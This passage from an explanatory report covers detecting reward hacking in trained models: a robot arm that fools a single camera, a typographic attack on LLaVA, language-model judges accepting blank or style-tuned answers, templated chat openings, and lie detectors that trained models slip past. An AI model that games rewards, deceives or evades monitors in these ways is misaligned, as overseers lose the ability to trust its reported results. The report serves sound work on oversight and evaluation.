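$$e_{\text{depth}}=|\mathbf d\cdot\mathbf c|,\qquad e_{\text{screen}}=\|\mathbf d-(\mathbf d\cdot\mathbf c)\,\mathbf c\|$$

An unskilled arm would tend to miss in all directions, so both errors would be large. An arm that exploits the view has a small screen error and a large depth error. For example, a level camera at 45 degrees between the $x$ and $y$ axes has $\mathbf c=(0.71,0.71,0)$. If the gripper stops at $\mathbf d=(0.10,0.10,0.01)$, the depth error is 0.14 and the screen error is 0.01, so the attempt looks almost perfect on camera even though it fails by a wide margin.

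The diagonal line of sight also explains why the gripper's final $x$ and $y$ positions, measured from the target, had a correlation of 0.90, since moving along the diagonal changes both together. An inability to learn the task probably doesn't explain the behavior, because the students had already solved the task with the same kind of learning algorithm and the environment's own reward.

#### Training with two views

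The students then trained the arm again, with a front view in half of the parallel simulations and a side view in the other half. A position that only looked right from the front would now earn less reward in the side-view simulations. Success rose from 7% to 41%, the corridor disappeared, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the target. This is good evidence that the single view had caused the exploit, although most attempts still missed the threshold for success.

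The write-up gives the original success rate as 7% in the results but 0% in the discussion. It also omits how often the gripper ended in the corridor before training, so there is no direct measurement of how much more common this became. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because there were so few training runs.

Viewing the trained arm confirmed this exploit, but nobody discovered it by watching videos. The hypothesis came first, and the test of the scorer then supported it. The rates came from the simulator's record of positions.

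### Testing an image that contains writing

The same tests apply to the picture of eight turtles with "sixx ttutttas" written above them, a typographic attack on LLaVA. The reviewer would first check that the picture scored higher than other pictures with the wrong number of turtles, then paint over the words and ask LLaVA to describe the picture again. If the description changes from six turtles to eight, the writing was responsible. Painting over an equally large patch of background would show whether the edit itself affects the description.

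To test whether the trick recurs, the reviewer would generate pictures from many seeds and from prompts that name other numbers and animals. Counting the pictures that contain writing at each checkpoint would show whether the trick became more common during training. Stable Diffusion sometimes adds unwanted text even without this training, so the count needs to include pictures from the model before training began.

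### Testing an overrated text answer

For a text answer, removing the cue can mean deleting words until nothing useful is left. Zhao and colleagues included a single blank space among the empty responses they gave to language-model judges. On general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the blank space 49.7% of the time and the word "Solution" 69.2% of the time, so the word accounted for only about 20 points of the acceptance rate. LLaMA3-70B accepted the blank space more often than "Solution" (76.8% compared with 69.6%), so the word wasn't the cue, but a reviewer who tried only "Solution" would have blamed it.

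Random noise doesn't explain these errors well either. A majority vote over several verdicts should remove much of the noise, but Zhao and colleagues found that it didn't reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt reduced the errors substantially, which suggests the question was part of the cause.

When the suspected cue is a style of writing, a reviewer can test this by rewriting the answer in plain words without changing its content. Wahi describes a revised prompt that made a model use the vocabulary its judge preferred. The share of the model's explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Nobody had retrained the model, so the exploit came from the prompt alone.

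### Recording the finding

A record should let someone else find the clip, repeat the test and judge how common the behaviour is. This invented example describes an arm like the one above:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Clip | Video from both cameras, with the seed, instruction and saved positions |
| Score | 0.91, compared with an average of 0.48 for all rollouts at this checkpoint |
| Checkpoint | Step 400,000 of the second training run |
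| Test performed | Moved the camera to the side: the clip's score fell to 0.22, while real successes fell from 0.93 to 0.88 |
| Estimated prevalence | 12 of 100 random rollouts (95% interval 7% to 20%), compared with 1 of 100 before training |

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, a report of reward hacking should also give the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. It also helps to record what first drew attention to the clip, such as a viewer's surprise, a falling success rate or an earlier prediction, because people tend to forget this once they know the answer.

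## What inspection costs, and which parts can be automated

Few studies report how long inspection takes, but one suggests about 40 seconds per sample. In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs that animate physical scenes, such as a ball rolling off a ramp. Each model wrote eight programs for each of 334 test scenes, and checking one model's 2,672 results by eye took about 30 hours. Because this took so long, people checked the smaller model (7 billion parameters) at every stage of training but the larger one (32 billion) only at the end.

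The total time may be higher, because Wang and colleagues elsewhere give 30 hours as the time per annotator, and two annotators labelled the videos in their main validation. Some programs fail to produce a playable video, which leaves more time for each of the others. DeepSeek-R1, for example, produced 2,136 playable videos, so 30 hours would allow about 51 seconds for each.

### What 30 hours of checking showed

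Each scene in the animation study comes with 4 to 12 statements about what the video should show, such as "Particle moves in spiraling trajectory". During reinforcement learning, three vision-language models judged each video against the statements, and a majority vote determined the reward. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judged the test videos, and people then judged the same videos.

| 7B model | Passed by the test judge | Passed by people | Agreement |
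|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| After learning from example programs | 4.4% | 6.1% | 88.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 15.8% | 88.7% |

For the 32B model after reinforcement learning, agreement was 86.9%. Wang and colleagues conclude that there was no clear evidence of reward hacking.

The column of human verdicts is the best support for this, because people played no part in the reward and they passed more than twice as many of the 7B model's animations after reinforcement learning as before it. The agreement rates are weaker evidence. The rate in the first row is 100% only because the untrained model produced almost nothing playable, which anyone can see.

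The published figures also allow a rough count of false positives. The agreement rates must cover only playable videos. If they covered all responses, the judge and the people could disagree on at most 4.4% + 6.1% = 10.5% of them in the second row, but the reported disagreement is 11.8%. Let $d$ be the share of all responses on which they disagree, $h$ the share that people passed and $j$ the share that the judge passed. The share that only the judge passed is then

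$$b=\frac{d-(h-j)}{2}$$

After reinforcement learning, 81.5% of responses were playable, so $d$ is 11.3% of 81.5%, or 9.2%, and $b=(9.2-4.7)/2$, or about 2.3%. Before training, 30.0% were playable, and the same calculation gives $b=0.9\%$. The number of responses the judge wrongly passed therefore rose from about 25 to about 60, but wrong passes made up about a fifth of all its passes both before and after training.

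This fits the conclusion that most of the improvement was real, but some of the 60 wrong passes may still have exploited the judge. A reviewer could watch all 60 in about 40 minutes and see whether they had anything in common.

The comparison also leaves out the three models that gave the reward during training. If the policy had learned a trick that fooled those three but not the test judge, people and the test judge would both have rejected the videos, so they would still have agreed. Scoring the same videos with those three models would have tested for this without more human work.

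Reading the training material took less work. Wang and colleagues looked at 50 of the scenes used for reinforcement learning and judged that 20% fell short of their standards, mostly because the descriptions were ambiguous or the statements didn't cover the whole scene. When the statements are incomplete, an animation can get the full reward while leaving out whatever they omit.

### How the inspected share shrinks

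If watching and labeling each clip takes 30 seconds, the 120 to 512 rollouts that Luo and colleagues used for their check before training would take 1 to 4.3 hours to review. The 5,040 rollouts from one of their training runs would take 42 hours. At 40 seconds per clip, the figure from the animation study, the 512 rollouts would take 5.7 hours and the 5,040 would take 56 hours.

Luo and colleagues also consider it feasible for a person to label the rollouts from one pass of the initial policy, but not those from every training run, since people use a learned reward to avoid that work. The animation study's reinforcement learning produced 38,400 responses per run, which would take one person about 427 hours to watch.

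If a reviewer has $H$ hours, and each of $N$ rollouts takes $t$ seconds to check, the share inspected is

$$f=\frac{3600\,H}{N\,t}$$

With four hours, this gives:

| Material | Rollouts | Share inspected at 30 seconds each | Share inspected at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drawer run | 5,040 | 9.5% | 0.95% |
| Eight drawer runs | 40,320 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| One humanoid run | 100,000 | 0.48% | 0.048% |

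The number of clips watched matters more than the share of rollouts they cover. Four hours is enough to watch 480 short clips, and finding nothing in 480 random clips limits prevalence to about 0.6%, whether they came from 5,000 rollouts or 100,000. A longer run of the same policy therefore weakens a random check less than the table suggests, although the policy may change during the run. Longer rollouts weaken the check more, because four hours is then enough for only 48 clips and the limit rises to about 6%. Separate training runs also add to the work, because each can develop its own exploit. Splitting 480 clips across eight runs leaves 60 for each and a limit of about 5% per run.

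Inspecting the work of language-model agents gets harder as their tasks get longer. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the best models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. An agent may finish a longer task much sooner than a person would, but a reviewer still has more work to check. If checking an attempt took 1% of the time a person would need for the task, a one-hour task would take 36 seconds to check and a 20-hour task would take 12 minutes. In four hours, a reviewer could then check only 20 attempts at the longer task, and finding no reward hacking in them would still be consistent with a prevalence of 14%.

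### Turning a finding into an automatic check

Once a person has found and described an exploit, a program or another model can often look for it in every rollout. For example, after Hong and colleagues noticed malformed objects in generated images, they built a scorer for such flaws, ArtifactReward, from about 200 labelled images.

They didn't retrain a model. ArtifactReward is an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a better question. The first version of the question was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" To improve it, they used automatic prompt optimization:

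1. The model answers the current question for each labelled image, which gives a probability of "yes", $p_{\text{yes}}$.
2. The program collects the mistakes, meaning clean images with $p_{\text{yes}}$ above 0.5 and flawed ones with $p_{\text{yes}}$ below 0.5.
3. A language model looks at samples of these mistakes, suggests what is wrong with the question and writes new versions.
4. The program scores every version on the labelled images, keeps the best few and repeats the process.

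The score for one image in step 4 is

$$LL=y\log p_{\text{yes}}+(1-y)\log(1-p_{\text{yes}})$$

where $y$ is 1 for a flawed image and 0 for a clean one. Suppose the model gives a flawed image a $p_{\text{yes}}$ of 0.3 with the old question and 0.8 with a new one. The score rises from −1.20 to −0.22, so the program favours the new question. A confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero.

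One of the resulting prompts tells the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two answers:

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{\text{yes}}-\log p_{\text{no}}}}=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues tested ArtifactReward on the 202 pairs of clean and malformed images described earlier. It scored the clean image higher in 161 pairs and tied in 2. Counting each tie as half correct, its accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.39 to 0.68 for eight existing scorers. If any of these pairs came from the images used to tune the question, 0.80 would overestimate its accuracy on new images.

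They then trained the image generator again with ArtifactReward added to each of the earlier rewards. GPT-4o graded the results from 0 to 1. These are the grades for the smaller generator:

| Original reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Visual appeal without it | Visual appeal with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (predicted human preference) | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
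| ORM (match with the prompt) | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Realism improved in every row. Visual appeal fell only where HPS was part of the reward, probably because the images lost some of the strong colours that HPS favours. The larger generator's images also became more realistic in every case, most of all with HPS, where their grade rose from 0.47 to 0.66.

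These results are encouraging, but models produced both the reward and the grades. A person could check more directly by counting malformed objects in a few hundred images from each generator, and would also notice if the generator had learned to make flaws that ArtifactReward misses.

### Critics that watch robot videos

A model could also look for problems without a list of known exploits. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time. They collected 175 videos of household tasks, most of them performed by a person using a hand-held grabber that resembles a robot's gripper. The bad examples showed the task completed in an undesirable way, such as handing someone scissors with the points towards them. GPT-4V saw up to 30 frames of each video and listed anything it judged undesirable.

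It found 69% of the problems that people had marked, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. But it criticised almost every video, passing only 6% of the good ones and finding fault with 93% of the bad ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups was about 50%, no better than guessing whether a video contained a problem.

Most of the errors came from perception. Of 262 criticisms, 116 described something that hadn't happened. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a written account of each video, it identified the undesirable step in 110 of 114 cases, although a written account already leaves out much irrelevant detail. In another test, people told GPT-4V which of the events it mentioned had not occurred. The share of its criticisms that were valid rose to 98%, and it passed 98% of the good videos, but it found fault with only 78% of the bad ones. Those figures show what a critic with perfect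 perception might do, but they don't describe an automatic system, because people did the checking.

Liang and colleagues describe several newer systems in their survey of robotic reward models. AHA and Guardian judge whether a robot completed a step and, if it didn't, explain why. VLAC-Cut divides a rollout into segments to keep or discard. RoboGaze reports when each failure occurred in a generated robot video. If accurate, these timings could save a reviewer a lot of work on long videos.

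The best recent test suggests that models that judge whether an agent succeeded need human checking. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell successes from failures in 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. Scores are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing gets 0.50.

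| Model | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | General-purpose | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.69 |
| Guardian | Built to judge robot failures | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Built to judge robot failures | 0.62 |
| FailSense | Built to judge robot failures | 0.50 |

All the purpose-built models did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest, and worse than the general models they were built from. One likely reason is that many developers create failures artificially, for example by altering a successful recording. A model can then do well by recognising traces of the alteration. In FailBench, 75% of the failures happened naturally.

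Accuracy depended most on what the models needed to see. They did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but little better than chance when it depended on contact, and none exceeded 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success", and more reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome helped the best model by only about 2 percentage points.

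An imperfect detector can still save viewing time. Suppose 5,000 high-scoring rollouts contain 50 exploits and the rest are real successes, and a detector correctly classifies 77% of each group. It would flag about 39 exploits and 1,140 successes, so about one in 31 flagged clips shows an exploit, compared with one in 100 of all the clips. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit, a reviewer would need to watch about 90 randomly chosen flagged clips, instead of 299 chosen from the full set.

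Real exploits would probably be harder to detect than this. Training selects behaviour that a vision-language model scores highly, and a detector built on a similar model may make the same mistake. These models also do worst on cases like a gripper that appears to hold an object without touching it.

### Language models that read many outputs at once

A language model can read a whole batch of text outputs and describe what they have in common. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o this way after training chat models of various sizes. They asked it to score each batch from 0 to 1 for strange text, such as repeated tokens, and for templates, such as identical openings. They also asked it to summarise the patterns it found.

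According to GPT-4o's analysis, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, began nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Responses from the Llama models often ended with an offer such as "Would you like additional information?" The scores were mostly below 0.35 and tended to be lower for larger models.

GPT-4o detected the repeated "Unfortunately" openings before any person reported them. It had to read responses in batches, because a single response that begins this way looks normal. But its instructions already named repeated openings as something to look for, so this doesn't show that it would detect an unfamiliar kind of exploit.

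Many of the templated responses were truthful, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a style that earns a high reward regardless of content. Rescoring the same responses without their templated opening would test this. A text search could then count the responses that use the opening at each checkpoint, without a person or language model rereading them.

Automated inspection also takes computing time. In the animation study, a training step took 296 seconds on average when a model judged only the program's code, and 579 seconds when the system ran the program and judged the video. But on a common set of test responses, video-based judgments matched human judgments 87.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for code-based ones.

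### Where automatic checks fail

#### Problems outside the training data

A detector works best on the examples its builders had in mind. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. For examples, they had models write honest and deceptive responses to the same prompts. Most of the deceptive responses followed an instruction to deceive, but in a small share the model deceived without being told to.

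| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for all deceptive responses | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Share of deceptive responses that were spontaneous | 9% | 4% |
| Spontaneous deceptive responses flagged | 9% | 2% |

The high overall AUROC hides this weakness because the cases the detector misses are a small part of the test, as they were for Robometer in the drawer study. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. These lies misled by omission or vague wording, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest response did. But an unnamed exploit may be just as subtle, so the detector could miss it and give a low count.

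#### Blind spots shared with the scorer

A check that reuses the scorer will probably repeat its errors. Luo and colleagues tried to correct Robometer by scoring each video twice, once with the real instruction and once with one that named the wrong drawer, and subtracting the second score from the first. The corrected scores still ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer hardly distinguished between the drawers. A separate classifier trained on the simulator's records did better. Training on its output raised the success rate without making wrong-object failures more common.

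Combining several models helps only if they make different mistakes. The three types of model that voted in the animation study agreed with people about 84% of the time in a separate test. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right

$$0.84^3+3\times0.84^2\times0.16\approx0.93$$

or 93% of the time. If all three failed on the same videos, it would be right only 84% of the time. About a fifth of the test judge's disagreements with people involved motion that left the frame, which it wrongly treated as visible. If the voting models shared that weakness, a program could gain reward by moving the difficult part of a scene off screen.

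#### Detectors used as rewards

A policy can learn to exploit a detector that helps set its reward. The lie-detector study shows how. It simulates a cheap labeller who is fooled by lies and a careful one who isn't, and sends only flagged responses to the careful one. An unflagged lie has a value of 2, an honest response 1 and a flagged lie −1. With the usual formula for preferences, the labels favour an unflagged lie over an honest response with probability

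$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1}\approx0.73$$

and a flagged lie with probability $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{1})$, or about 0.12. The labels therefore discourage the lies that the detector catches and encourage those that it misses.

With a detector set to catch 99% of the lies in its own data, 34% of the smallest Llama model's responses after training were still undetected lies, compared with 14% of the largest model's. The models had already produced some undetected lies before reinforcement learning, and the larger ones produced fewer afterwards. The detector was useful, but its 99% detection rate is a poor predictor of how honest the trained model will be.

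Hollinsworth and colleagues used the detector only to label the training data and did not penalise the policy directly for setting it off. They cite earlier studies in which models trained directly against a monitor learned to evade it.

The safest arrangement is to keep at least one detector out of training. Yao and colleagues did this in their main experiments on models that answer questions about images. They had thousands of answers from hundreds of checkpoints to label, too many for people, so they used a large vision-language model but kept it out of the reward. In their chart experiment, the same model helped to set the reward. If it also labelled the final answers, that experiment's drop in reward hacking is less convincing, because training a policy on a model's judgments tends to improve that model's ratings of it.

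ArtifactReward carries the same risk. Once it is part of the reward, its score is no longer independent evidence that the images have fewer flaws. A second version, tuned on different labelled images and kept out of the image generator's training, would be a better monitor. The two versions would still share many weaknesses if they used the same underlying model.

### A sample weekly budget

Suppose one person has four hours a week to inspect a robot's training run, a detector for known exploits already exists, and each clip takes 30 seconds. One reasonable split is:

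| Activity | Time | Clips | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random viewing | 2 hours | 240 | Clips drawn at random from the latest checkpoint |
| Targeted viewing | 1 hour 15 minutes | 150 | Clips with the highest scores, from around sudden jumps in reward, or on which two scorers disagree |
| Auditing the detector | 45 minutes | 90 | 30 clips that the detector flagged and 60 high-scoring clips that it passed |

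Random viewing gets the most time because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what an exploit looks like. If the reviewer finds no exploits in 240 clips, prevalence is probably below about 1.3%, or 1.8% if the reviewer notices only 70% of exploits. Targeted viewing is more likely to find rare exploits that score well, but it can't be used to estimate prevalence.

The audit measures both false alarms and missed exploits. If 24 of the 30 flagged clips contain real exploits, about 80% of the detector's flags are correct, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 92%. If none of the 60 passed clips contains an exploit, the share of passed clips that do is probably below 5%. The reviewer should label all 90 clips without knowing which ones the detector flagged. Running the detector each week on a stored set of known exploits adds another test without taking any of the reviewer's time.

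The split of review time should change as the project goes on. A new scorer has no detector to audit yet, so the reviewer can spend the auditing time labelling rollouts from the initial policy. Once a program can reliably count a known exploit, the reviewer can stop looking for it and watch clips that no check explains, such as those where unusual movements score highly.

Longer rollouts need a different plan, because two hours of random viewing covers only 24 five-minute clips, and finding no reward hacking in them is consistent with a prevalence of up to about 12%. Watching at higher speed or using timestamps from a model to skip ahead would cover more, but the reviewer should still watch a few clips in full to check what these shortcuts miss.

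Any exploit the detector missed should go into its labelled examples. Hong and colleagues' method needs only about 200 labelled examples. At 30 seconds each, a person could label enough for a new detector in under two hours, if someone has already found enough examples of the exploit.
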